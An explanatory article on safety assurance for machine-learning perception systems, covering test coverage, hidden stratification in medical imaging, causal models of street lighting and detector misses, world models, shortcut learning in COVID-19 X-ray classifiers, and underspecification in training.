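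Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance built software for these steps and connected the network to a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. A script changed the weather during the drive, and the network produced a confidence value from the weather, road type and speed. This demonstrates that the method can run from a hazard to a displayed confidence value. They did not try it in a real car or compare the confidence values with how often the detector succeeded, so it is unknown whether the detector works nine times in ten when the display shows 0.9.

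### How many combinations to test

The six attributes in the table already give 2 × 5 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 1,350 combinations. The table leaves out the angle of the sun, the surface of the ground and the type of car park, which are also in the hazard analysis. Each additional attribute with three levels triples the total, although some combinations cannot occur.

Software testers often settle for pairwise coverage, in which every level of each attribute occurs at least once with every level of every other attribute. Surrounding light and fog have five levels each, which gives 25 pairs. Each test can contain only one of these pairs, so pairwise coverage needs at least 25 tests. Here 25 are enough, because 25 well-chosen tests can cover all 180 pairs of levels from the whole table.

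Pairwise testing greatly reduces the number of tests because it does not target failures that need three conditions at once. Suppose the detector misses people only in twilight, with heavy rain and weak headlights. A pairwise test plan will include each pair of these conditions but may not include all three together. The table allows 806 combinations of three levels from different attributes. Each test contains 20 of them, so 25 tests can cover at most 500, leaving at least 306 untried. Covering all 806 would take at least 75 tests.

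Pairwise coverage also does not account for the order in which conditions occur. A car that drives from bright sun into a dark garage may be nearly blind for a moment while its camera adjusts, even if it passed its tests in both kinds of light. Engineers also cannot establish a failure rate from one success with a pair of conditions, because that requires many repetitions.

### Variables that nobody listed

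Some of the clearest evidence on missing variables comes from medicine, where specialists can return to old images and look for what the labels left out. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a network trained to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. A radiologist who reviewed the network's mistakes found that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition.

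The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and only 0.77 for cases without. AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than one without it. The overall figure looked respectable because 80% of the cases in the test set had drains. Patients with drains were already being treated, so the network did worse on untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal.

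Any radiologist can see a chest drain, but this variable was missing because the labels named diseases and not treatments. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call such unrecognised subgroups "hidden stratification", and they compare three ways to find them. Experts can write a fuller list of subgroups in advance, but it will contain only what they think of. They can also look for patterns in the errors, as the radiologist did, but they may overlook a rare group. Or an algorithm can group similar images, after which people examine the groups with the most errors. This worked well on the chest X-rays, where drains appeared in 17% of the pneumothorax cases in a group with many errors and 84% of those in a group with few. On X-rays of limbs, the same technique hardly separated images with metal implants from the rest.

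Automatic grouping has since improved. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) applied it to a network that detects enlarged hearts, using 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually rich records. Accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded variables such as sex, age or the direction of the X-ray beam, and from 0.61 to about 0.9 across 15 groups that the algorithm found. One group contained many patients with pacemakers. When the team retrained the network to do better on that group, its balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%, though only 200 test images had labels for pacemakers.

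The method probably causes part of the wider range. The algorithm groups images partly by the network's predictions, so it can put images that the network scored highly into the same group. In the worst group, the network correctly identified 98% of the enlarged hearts but only 2% of the normal ones, because it classified almost every image as positive. Knowing where such errors gather is useful, but a hospital cannot exclude "images that the network scores highly" in advance.

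Other differences had no explanation in the records. For example, two groups with support devices, such as tubes, had similar profiles, but the network found 39% of the enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that specialists examine such images for a shared feature and, if they find none, that hospitals send similar cases to a doctor. Sending these cases to a doctor can reduce harm even if nobody has identified the missing variable.

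The groups also depend on the features the algorithm starts from. With features from a general image model, Bissoto and colleagues found a group of men with a high body-mass index. With features from a model trained on biomedical data, they missed that association but found groups with lung diseases and a group of older patients. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that training encourages networks to ignore variation irrelevant to their task. A subtle difference in how a hospital takes its images may therefore barely show up in a network's features even when it causes errors.

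A better confidence value does not solve this problem. Confidence values are calibrated if, for example, the detector is right in 99% of the cases that receive a value of 0.99. A detector might find 99.5% of pedestrians in ordinary dry daylight but only half of those standing against a polished, reflective wall. If such walls occur in 1% of dry daylight scenes and the system has no variable for them, a confidence of 0.99 for dry daylight is almost perfectly calibrated, even though the detector has only a 50% chance of finding a pedestrian in front of such a wall.

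Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* that if a world model, a learned model that predicts how a machine's surroundings will develop, has no way to represent a hazard, better calibration cannot recover it. They propose that developers judge a possible future by whether including it would change what the machine does. A pedestrian who might step out from behind a van matters even if the chance is small, because the possibility may make it wrong to accelerate. This is a good test for variables that somebody has already proposed, and it could shorten a long list of them. It helps less with the polished wall, which someone first has to think of.

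### Can a computer find the variables?

An algorithm might extract variables that people overlook from the images, but it would generally need labels or further assumptions. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved, in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, that an algorithm with neither cannot in general learn a disentangled representation, in which each factor behind the data, such as the position or colour of an object, has its own coordinate.

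A small example shows why. Let $z_1$ stand for rain and $z_2$ for darkness, and suppose that each follows a standard normal distribution independently of the other. Now define two mixtures:

$$u = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The mixtures $u$ and $v$ are also independent and standard normal, and together they contain the same information as rain and darkness. They could therefore produce any collection of images that rain and darkness could. An algorithm given only the images cannot determine which pair is the real one, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that even infinitely many images would not help. The theorem shows that any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density has infinitely many indistinguishable alternatives in which every new coordinate mixes all the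 old ones.

The theorem covers arbitrary data, so real images might still have some structure that favours the right answer. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven data sets. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some models separated the factors well, but there seemed to be no way to identify them without the true labels, which a team looking for unknown variables does not have.

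Later work avoids the theorem's limits by adding information, often from interventions, in which someone sets a factor from outside. Ahuja, Mahajan and Wang (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, showed that perfect interventions can identify the factors up to their order and scale. Intuitively, an intervention removes the usual dependence between a factor and its causes, which changes the range of values that occur together. With imperfect interventions, each recovered factor may still be mixed with a few others. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) drops most restrictions on how the factors produce the data, but requires two interventions on every factor.

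"Up to order and scale" means that the algorithm may return rain as its third coordinate, in unknown units, and a person still has to recognise it as rain. According to *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023), some ambiguity of this kind is unavoidable unless the algorithm receives more direct supervision. The interventions are also a practical obstacle. A car park operator can switch off the lights but cannot create fog without also changing the light. A simulator can change one factor at a time, but only because its programmers have already listed the factors.

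These methods have also done poorly outside simulations. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three of them on a box containing a coloured lamp, two rotating polarising filters and a camera. Five settings controlled the box, so the true factors were known, but none of the methods recovered them consistently. One scored 0.89 out of 1 on images from a simple noise-free simulation of the box and 0.29 on real images, probably because ordinary noise in the lamp and sensors disrupted it. Another, which combined the camera with other sensors, recovered the lamp's colours but not the angles of the filters.

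A network trained on labelled images from the same box did recover all five settings, so the images contained the information and the labels made the difference. Large real data sets with known factors are still hard to obtain, so *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) used synthetic data in its experiments. For a car or a medical scanner today, it is more dependable for people to name the variables through hazard analysis, label data for them, and use automatic grouping to look for any they missed.

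A model with the right variables can still be wrong about their effects. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives an example in which an algorithm can identify the hidden variables, up to order and scale, but the resulting model wrongly describes interventions on them. An engineer who knows that rain and darkness both matter still has to find out how each affects the detector.

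## Causal relations between conditions, model errors and harm

Street lamps help a camera see, yet a car's driving log can make them look dangerous. Imagine a log of 20,000 scenes, each with one pedestrian, half of them at night. Lamps are on in 90% of the night scenes and 5% of the day scenes. The detector misses these shares of the pedestrians (all the figures are invented):

| | Lamps on | Lamps off |
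|---|---|---|
| Night | 4% | 8% |
| Day | 0.8% | 1% |

The detector misses a smaller share of pedestrians with the lamps on, both by day and at night. But if an engineer sorts the log by lamps alone, the lamps appear to more than double the miss rate, because they are mostly on when it is dark and the detector misses more pedestrians in the dark. With the lamps on, it missed 360 of 9,000 pedestrians at night and 4 of 500 by day, or 364 of 9,500 in total (3.8%). With the lamps off, it missed 80 of 1,000 at night and 95 of 9,500 by day, or 175 of 10,500 in total (1.7%).

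If the city switched every lamp on, day and night, half the scenes would still be at night, so the detector would miss 400 of 10,000 pedestrians at night and 80 of 10,000 by day, or 2.4% overall. With every lamp off, it would miss 800 and 100, or 4.5%. A city that turned off its lamps to save electricity would therefore raise the overall miss rate from 2.7% to 4.5%, although one might infer from the log that the rate would fall to 1.7%.

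The figures of 3.8% and 1.7% are associations, which describe how often a miss occurs among scenes where the lamps happen to be on or off. The figures of 2.4% and 4.5% describe an intervention, in which someone sets the lamps from outside. The usual notation for an intervention is "do". With $t$ for the time of day and $l$ for the state of the lamps,

$$P(\text{miss} \mid l) = \sum_t P(\text{miss} \mid l, t)\,P(t \mid l)$$

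$$P(\text{miss} \mid do(l)) = \sum_t P(\text{miss} \mid l, t)\,P(t)$$

The association and the intervention differ only in their weights. In the association, lit lamps are evidence about the time of day, so a scene with lit lamps is 95% likely to be at night. Under the intervention they are no longer evidence, because switching on a lamp at noon does not make it night.

A monitor in the car that can only read whether the lamps are on should use the association and estimate a 3.8% chance of a miss when they are on, since nobody has interfered with them and lit lamps are good evidence of darkness. Engineers deciding whether to change something, such as the lighting, the car's speed or the training images, need the figure for the intervention.

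### Structural causal models

A structural causal model makes such calculations systematic. As the University of Oxford's *Structural causal models* defines it, the model has a graph of arrows from causes to effects, and each variable is a function of its direct causes and a noise term. For the street lamps,

$$T = f_T(U_T), \qquad L = f_L(T, U_L), \qquad Y = f_Y(T, L, U_Y)$$

where $T$ is the time of day, $L$ the lamps and $Y$ whether the detector misses the pedestrian. The noise terms $U$ stand for everything the model leaves out, such as a blown bulb or the colour of someone's coat. To represent an intervention on the lamps, an engineer deletes the equation for $L$, writes "on" in its place and leaves the other two equations alone.

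The same equations can answer a third kind of question, called a counterfactual, which asks what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. For example, if the detector missed a woman at night under an unlit lamp, an engineer may want to know whether it would have detected her with the lamp on. The engineer works out which values of the noise terms fit what happened, sets the lamp to on in the equations, and recomputes the result with the same noise values.

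The miss rates alone don't determine whether the detector would have found the woman if the lamp had been on. Night scenes might have a fixed order of difficulty, with the detector missing the hardest 8% without lamps and the hardest 4% with them. Lamps would then have helped it find half of the people it missed in the dark, so the woman had an even chance of being found. Alternatively, the lamp might have let the detector find everyone it missed in the dark, while glare caused it to miss a different 4%. In that case, it would certainly have found her. Both possibilities produce the same miss rates in every log and in every trial of the lamps.

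Critics of structural causal models object to their "cross-world" assumptions for this reason. These assumptions concern how the same scene would turn out under two conditions, only one of which can be observed. Most assurance decisions can avoid the problem because they concern rates. For example, a city choosing its lighting needs only the 2.4% and the 4.5%. Determining what caused a particular accident, however, requires counterfactuals.

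### From a gap in the data to an unsafe action

Burton places conditions such as the lamps in a longer causal chain, adapted from an established model of how faults in computer systems lead to failures. First, a limit in the training data or the design leaves the model with an insufficiency. A triggering condition then turns the insufficiency into an erroneous output. If the post-processing does not compensate for the error, the system can take an unsafe action.

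Engineers can try to break the chain at any link, and Burton sorts the evidence for an assurance case into four categories that roughly correspond to the links:

| Link | Example | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limit in data or design creates an insufficiency | Few training images of unlit streets | Better-balanced training set, or a different type of network | Effect of design-time measures, such as how much of the operational design domain the images cover |
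| A triggering condition produces an erroneous output | A lamp fails and the network misses a woman | Training on altered images, or keeping the car out of the condition | Tests of the model's insufficiencies, such as its robustness and the pattern of its errors |
| Compensation fails | A cross-check with radar does not find her either | Plausibility checks, a second sensor | Diagnostic coverage, the share of errors that operation-time measures catch |
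| The failure leads to an unsafe action | The car does not brake | Lower speed in poor conditions | Direct measurement of the whole system's failure rate |

Direct measurement covers all the links at once, but Burton thinks it will typically not be enough. Failures are not equally likely on every input, and the lower the tolerable failure rate, the more precisely the tests must estimate the actual rate. Evidence about the separate links lets engineers draw some conclusions about combinations that the road tests did not include, provided they know how the links depend on each other.

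Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 20% in heavy rain, and that it rains heavily a tenth of the time. Each sensor then misses 2.9% overall. Rain is a common cause of these misses. Even if the sensors fail independently within each kind of weather, both miss the same pedestrian in 0.41% of cases, about five times the 0.08% an engineer would calculate by treating them as independent overall. The radar detects 97% of all pedestrians, but its diagnostic coverage for the camera's misses is only 86%, because many of those misses happen in the rain.

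The measures available late in the causal chain also affect what engineers must require earlier. Post-processing can correct an isolated error more easily than several in a row, and a phantom pedestrian more easily than a missed one, which is also the more dangerous error. Burton therefore suggests that it may be better to train a network to miss as few people as possible, even if it reports more phantoms, than to balance the two kinds of error. In his analysis of a pedestrian detector, he lists no measure during operation for objects that the network misclassifies, so engineers have to rely on a balanced training set and calibrated confidence values. For phantoms caused by changes in the world since training, he lists no design-time measure, only a check in operation for unfamiliar inputs.

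Burton calls his chain a causal model, but it has no equations, and somebody still has to establish how strongly each link depends on the one before. He would use engineering judgement and measured correlations, but, as in the street lamp example, a correlation can even have the opposite sign to the causal effect. For the part of the chain inside the computer, a team can fairly easily get better evidence by intervening. It can train several networks with extra images of unlit streets and several without them, then compare their misses. It needs several of each because results vary from one training run to the next. For the conditions outside the car, the team needs a model of the surroundings.

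### Models of the surroundings

The simplest kind is an ontology, an organised vocabulary of the things a car can meet and the relations between them. SOCA, a method of domain analysis for automated driving, is similar. It divides a road layout into zones and works through the combinations of situations that can arise in them. For the lamps, an ontology would list night and day, and on and off, which gives four combinations to test. This helps testers avoid missing a combination, but a static list doesn't include how common each one is or the effect of switching a lamp.

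A Bayesian network adds the probabilities. It could hold the three tables of the street-lamp example (the share of night scenes, the probability of lit lamps given the time of day, and the probability of a miss given both) and return 3.8% when a car observes lit lamps. The valet-parking network in the previous section works this way. Such a network suits a confidence display, but using the display to guide action is riskier. Cars and drivers slow down in fog, so records may show more misses at low speed. A network fitted to those records without a variable for fog would make speeding up look like a way to reduce misses.

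The arrows of a Bayesian network need not point from causes to effects. A network with an arrow from the lamps to the time of day can represent exactly the same probabilities as one with the arrow reversed. The two networks then give the same results for every question about observations, but different results for interventions. If the arrow from the lamps to the time of day is read as causal, the network predicts a miss rate of 3.8% when the lamps are switched on everywhere and 1.7% when they are switched off.

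In *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues (2026) at the University of York propose a model intended for assurance from the start. The model combines logical constraints, probabilities and causal dependencies in one machine-checkable representation. It covers the environment, the context and the system's internal state, and defines the circumstances in which the system can operate safely. Its intended uses include analysing hazards, deriving requirements, verifying probabilistic guarantees and monitoring the system during operation.

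The demonstration is much narrower than that list. Zou and colleagues illustrate the method with examples from automated driving, mainly of hazard analysis and of deriving safety requirements, and their abstract mentions no experiment on a working vehicle. They describe the method as independent of any domain, which driving examples alone cannot establish. A worked example can show at most that engineers can write down such a model and trace a requirement through it, not that the model's arrows match what causes what on the road.

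Even so, there is a good argument for a shared model. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that perception software, planners, simulators, monitors and safety cases may differ in what they treat as uncertain or acceptable. If the test team defines "poor visibility" as below 200 metres but the monitor reacts only below 100, the tests and the car can both meet their specifications even though nobody has dealt with visibility between 100 and 200 metres. A single model with explicit definitions would expose the mismatch.

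Learned world models, which predict how a scene will develop, are no substitute for causal analysis. Zou writes that such a model may learn that poor visibility is associated with more collisions, while assurance has to establish how worsening visibility itself affects safety. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey, likewise concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety. Errors can enter through the observations, the model's memory, its evaluation of plans or the execution of an action, and later updates can preserve them.

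Many of these models take the car's own action as an input, but that is not enough to predict the effects of interventions. Ma and colleagues explain why with the example of a car turning left across oncoming traffic. The car can wait, creep forward or accelerate, and each choice changes what the other drivers do. But the training data contain only the outcome of the action the driver chose. If careful drivers accelerated only when the oncoming car had already begun to slow, a model trained on their trips may predict that accelerating makes other cars slow down. The model would be very accurate on similar trips but wrong about a car that accelerates without waiting for the oncoming car to slow.

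### Guarantees relative to a model

A more ambitious approach would prove that an AI system's actions are safe. David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed it in 2024 under the name Guaranteed Safe AI, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop it. The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, a podcast episode with Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, two researchers in the field, describes three parts. A world model calculates how the AI system affects the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier uses the world model to check that a proposed action meets the specification. Proponents hope to give AI the explicit assumptions and tolerances that engineers already use for bridges and power plants.

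Because the verifier examines actions, its world model must correctly predict the effects of interventions. Suppose the specification allows a miss rate of at most 2%, and an AI system that manages a city's electricity proposes to turn off the street lamps. If the world model wrongly has a causal arrow from the lamps to the time of day, it predicts a miss rate of 1.7%. The verifier can then validly prove from the model that the action is acceptable, even though the true rate would be 4.5%.

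Nobody would draw that particular arrow, but with hundreds of variables, some wrong arrows will be far less obvious, and a formal proof does not protect against them. The York proposal and Guaranteed Safe AI could both make reasoning from a causal model much more reliable, but both still need a way to obtain the model.

### Why the logs do not settle the graph

Observations can determine some of the arrows in a causal graph. Suppose dirt on the lens and fog both lower the contrast of an image and are otherwise unrelated. Dirt and fog will then be independent across the whole log, but dependent among low-contrast images, where ruling out fog makes dirt more likely. This pattern appears when the arrows from dirt and fog both point to contrast, and algorithms that search for causal graphs use it.

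Different causal graphs can produce the same statistical patterns in data. If dirt lowers contrast and low contrast lowers the detector's confidence, then dirt provides no further information about confidence once the contrast is known. The same would be true if contrast were a cause of both, or if the causal order were reversed. Engineers cannot distinguish these three graphs from any number of logged images without further assumptions, for instance about the order of events in time.

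Variables missing from the log cause more trouble in practice. In the night scenes, the detector missed 4% of people under lit lamps and 8% without them. The lamps may have no effect on the camera, and the difference may come from an unlogged variable, such as whether the scene is on a main road or in a narrow lane. Suppose the detector misses 3% of people on main roads and 9% in lanes, whatever the lighting. If a sixth of the lit scenes and five sixths of the unlit ones are in lanes, the logged miss rates will again be 4% and 8%. An engineer who adjusts for the time of day, as in the formula above, will wrongly conclude that the lamps reduce misses.

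Recording the type of road would solve this problem, but engineers should not adjust for every variable they can record. Lamps help by making the image brighter. If an engineer compares only scenes with equally bright images, even a very useful lamp will seem to have little or no effect, because the comparison excludes the change in brightness through which it works. Engineers need the graph before they can tell that they should adjust for the type of road but not for brightness.

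Elias Bareinboim and colleagues have proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which concerns the three levels of association, intervention and counterfactual. Under this theorem, data from one level are almost never enough to answer every question at a higher level. For almost any structural causal model, another model produces exactly the same observations but gives a different answer about some intervention. Likewise, for almost any model, another agrees with it on every observation and every intervention but disagrees on some counterfactual, as the two stories about the woman under the lamp do. "Almost any" means here that a model drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being an exception.

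An engineer who adds causal assumptions to the data can establish far more than the theorem allows from data alone. In the first example, the log and the graph together gave the 2.4% and the 4.5% without any intervention. Data alone can also settle some particular questions, but the theorem implies that even a very large collection of driving logs will not make causal assumptions unnecessary in general.

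### Asking experts

Most safety teams would get the graph from people who know the system. *CausalOps* (2023), which proposes how companies should build and maintain causal models, assigns this job to system and safety engineers, who draw on the hazard analyses they have already done. Safety engineers then use the finished model, for instance to look for triggering conditions.

Experts can reliably supply many of the arrows. Everyone knows that nightfall causes the lamps to switch on and not the reverse, but the log doesn't contain this information. An optical engineer can add that light affects the detector only through the image. Experts are less dependable about which arrows should be absent. Leaving out an arrow from road type to missed pedestrians is a strong claim that road type has no direct effect on whether pedestrians are missed. A reviewer is less likely to question this omission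 than an arrow somebody drew, because it appears on the diagram only as empty space.

Circularity is also a risk if the same engineers supply the hazard analysis, the graph and the interpretation, because an oversight in the hazard analysis will reappear in the other two and look like agreement. It would help to have a separate group draw its own graph before seeing the original, mostly because the disagreements would show where to run an experiment.

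Logs can refute some expert graphs. If a graph allows the lamps to affect misses only through the brightness of the image, then among night scenes of equal brightness on the same type of road, misses should be equally common with lamps on and off. A clear difference would mean that the graph is wrong. But the three-variable graph at the start of this section has an arrow between every pair of variables, so it implies no independence and is compatible with any log. Yang and Bareinboim note in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* that the stronger constraints a graph can encode are harder to falsify, and that no experiment could falsify some of them.

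### Running the experiment

The most convincing way to learn how street lamps affect a detector's misses is to switch the lamps on and off at random. If a team does this on a closed street by tossing a coin, neither the hour nor the type of road can influence which scenes are lit, so the difference in misses between lit and unlit scenes is due to the lamps. The detector can run without controlling a vehicle, so the experiment need not endanger anyone.

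Smaller effects need larger trials. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the standard formula for comparing two rates gives about 550 pedestrians with lamps on and 550 with lamps off to distinguish miss rates of 4% and 8%. Distinguishing the daytime rates of 0.8% and 1% takes about 35,000 in each group. A safety-critical detector should have far lower miss rates than these, so a direct trial will be too expensive for many conditions.

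Results from a trial on one street may also not apply elsewhere. Lamps on other streets may be a different colour, and paid volunteers on a test track do not behave like people hurrying for a bus. For conditions that nobody can control, such as fog, teams can look for natural experiments, in which something unrelated to the detector changes the condition. Random bulb failures provide a natural experiment for lighting, as long as the city does not repair the lamps on main roads first.

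A causal graph can help to decide which data to collect. *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) examines reduced friction between tyre and road, and uses the causal relations to derive requirements for data from real traffic and from simulation. The case is a good choice because drivers who notice ice slow down. A data set of icy roads that omits speed and whether the driver knew about the ice could make low friction seem nearly harmless. An automated car that failed to notice the ice would not slow down, so it would lack that protection.

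### Simulation and its borrowed graph

In a simulator, a team can rerun the same scene, with the same pedestrian and random noise, and change only the lamp. The team can then observe the counterfactual outcome for the simulated street, which is impossible on a real street.

The objection is that the simulator's programmers wrote the causal relations into it. If they left out the glare of a lamp on wet asphalt, glare will never cause a missed detection in the simulation, however many scenes the team runs. A simulation therefore calculates the consequences of a causal graph and cannot be independent evidence for it.

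This objection applies to the simulated scene much more than to the detector. Even if the detector is a black box, engineers can run it on any image and see what it returns, whereas they would have to guess how a human driver would respond. It is less certain that the detector responds to a simulated image as it would to a photograph of the same street. A team can check this where it has real trials. If switching the lamps on a closed street halves the misses and switching them in the simulator does the same, there is some reason to trust the simulator for a lamp of another colour, but much less for snow.

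*Summary of robust agents learn causal world model* sets out a theorem that, under certain assumptions and for almost all worlds, anyone who knows what a near-optimal agent would do under every relevant intervention can reconstruct the causal graph of the variables that matter to its goal. The closer the agent is to optimal, the better the reconstruction. The theorem implies that a system that copes with every such change must in some sense have learned what causes what. But using it to obtain a graph for assurance would be nearly circular, because the team would first have to know that the system does well under all those interventions, which is roughly what the assurance case is supposed to demonstrate.

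A team will often finish with two or three graphs that experts find plausible and that neither logs nor trials have refuted. It can then check the safety claim under each. Suppose a power cut puts out every street lamp in the city. If the lamps themselves help the camera, the detector will miss 4.5% of pedestrians. If road type explains the whole difference between roads with and without lamps, by day as well as at night, the miss rate will stay at 2.7%. The team can claim a rate below 5% without deciding between the graphs, because the claim is true under both. To claim a rate below 3%, it has to test the effect of the lamps by switching some of them on or off.

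## What tests of a black box reveal about the rule it has learned

Engineers can run even a black-box detector on any image, so they can experiment on it much more easily than on a street. Its output depends only on the image (unless the software has a random element), so if an engineer alters some pixels and the output changes, the alteration caused the change. An unlogged variable such as the type of road cannot distort this result, although it could distort a conclusion drawn from the driving log.

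However, safety claims concern coats and lamps rather than pixels. Suppose the detector gives a low score to a man in a black coat, and an engineer wants to know whether a yellow coat would raise it. The engineer measures

$$M(g(x)) - M(x)$$

where $x$ is the original image, $M(x)$ is the detector's score for it, and $g$ is whatever produces the version with the yellow coat. $M$ is the real detector, but $g$ may be a person with image-editing software, a simulator or a generative network, and it may produce the wrong image. The edit might leave a hard edge around the coat, and the detector might respond to the edge. It might also omit the light that a yellow coat reflects onto the man's hands.

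The engineer can check for the edge by repainting the coat in its original black with the same software. If the score still rises, the colour is probably not the reason. But this control would not reveal the missing reflections, because a black coat reflects hardly any light.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

In 2020, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what they responded to. Their first dataset contained 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19, all from one US hospital, and 408 with it, taken from figures in scientific papers and other online sources. Every systematic difference between the two sources therefore matched the presence or absence of the disease, so a network could score well by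 recognising where an image came from. This is called shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but does not reliably predict it elsewhere.

DeGrave and colleagues report that the networks had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources, but only 0.76 on images from the region of Valencia in Spain. Guessing gives 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over chance. Networks trained on the Spanish collection did no better, although it seemed less prone to shortcuts because its images with and without COVID-19 came from the same region. Their AUC was 0.995 on new Spanish images and 0.70 on the first collection.

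This fall in performance remained when the team repeated the test and counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They did this because some people with COVID-19 have normal-looking lungs, so a network that recognised only genuine signs of the disease would do worse in a collection with more such people. The fall also remained when they used simpler networks.

To find the shortcuts, the team first made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the sources. The team then swapped the letters between an image with COVID-19 and one without. The network's estimated probability of disease for the patient without COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to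 about 50%. For the patient with COVID-19, it fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%.

As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging by the reported p-values, only four of these swaps raised the healthy patient's score by more than the letters did, and none lowered the other patient's score by more. The letters clearly mattered, but the network still classified the second image as positive without its original letters, so other features mattered too. One was the position of the shoulders, which were higher in the images of patients with COVID-19. Moving a healthy patient's shoulders to the top of the image multiplied the network's estimated odds of disease by more than 600, although the estimated probability stayed below 1%.

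The team also trained generative networks to make healthy X-rays resemble positive ones, and vice versa. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class. But the networks changed the lungs, the letters and the borders of the image all at once, so this test could not separate the signs of disease from the shortcuts. Swapping the letters by hand was cruder but gave a clearer result, because it changed nothing else.

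The usual precaution of testing at another hospital would not have caught every shortcut. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam almost as well in the other collection, with AUCs above 0.94. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a network that recognised men would appear to detect some COVID-19 in each. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance.

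Data sets and models have changed since then, but the problem remains. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, from 2025, notes that shortcut learning is not limited to COVID-19 or to particular types of network, and that adding data does not necessarily help. The retinal photographs whose width revealed the diagnosis are another example. Careful collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used "detective" networks, each meant to respond to one irrelevant property of an X-ray. These networks found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in a COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three curated by medical professionals. This method can find only the shortcuts that someone has built a detective to look for.

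Some newer models also lose much less accuracy in other hospitals. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 systematic review, includes a model for COVID-19 in CT scans with an AUC of 0.91 on its developers' data and 0.90 elsewhere. The AUC of a model for prostate cancer fell from 0.95 to 0.91. These results are encouraging, but the review covers only six studies, and we can't tell from the scores which features the models use, because a shortcut present in every hospital would produce the same small drop.

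### Equal scores, different rules

The earlier papers on COVID-19 mostly described how to train a network but did not supply the trained network. DeGrave told Physics World (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*) that one set of directions could produce a range of models because training is partly random. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues studied how much such differences matter. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but is not used in training.

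In the COVID-19 collections, relying on the shortcut produced very high scores, so retraining the network would usually have produced the same fault. With underspecification, a good rule and a bad one score equally well on the data, and chance or a minor setting determines which one the network learns.

A model of an epidemic shows how this happens. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a daily rate of

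$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}$$

where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Case numbers from the first weeks can determine this difference but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. For instance, a growth rate of 0.2 fits $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$, and it fits $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ just as well. In the standard model that D'Amour and colleagues use, the first pair implies that about 30% of the population will be ill at the peak, and the second that fewer than 5% will be. Nobody could choose between the two forecasts by checking them against more data from the same weeks.

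D'Amour and colleagues also found underspecification in real genetic data. They studied predictors that estimate the pressure inside a person's eye from genetic variants. People tend to inherit some variants together, so when a variant that affects eye pressure nearly always appears with a neighbouring one that has no effect, a predictor can use either. Developers usually group the variants into clusters and keep one from each. The team trained 1,000 predictors, each with a different selection of variants, on data from mostly British people.

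All 1,000 predictors performed about equally well on other British people. Their performance varied far more on a group the study classed as "non-British", probably because the harmless variants accompany the important ones less reliably in that group. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A developer who picked the best predictor on the British test set would have learned almost nothing about which one would work best on the other group. The variants chosen by a standard tool had a slight advantage on the British data and none on the non-British data.

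For deep networks, D'Amour and colleagues often changed only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Fifty image classifiers that differed only in their seeds had accuracies of about 75.9%, with a spread of roughly 0.1 percentage points. The team studied computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, and found evidence of underspecification in all of them.

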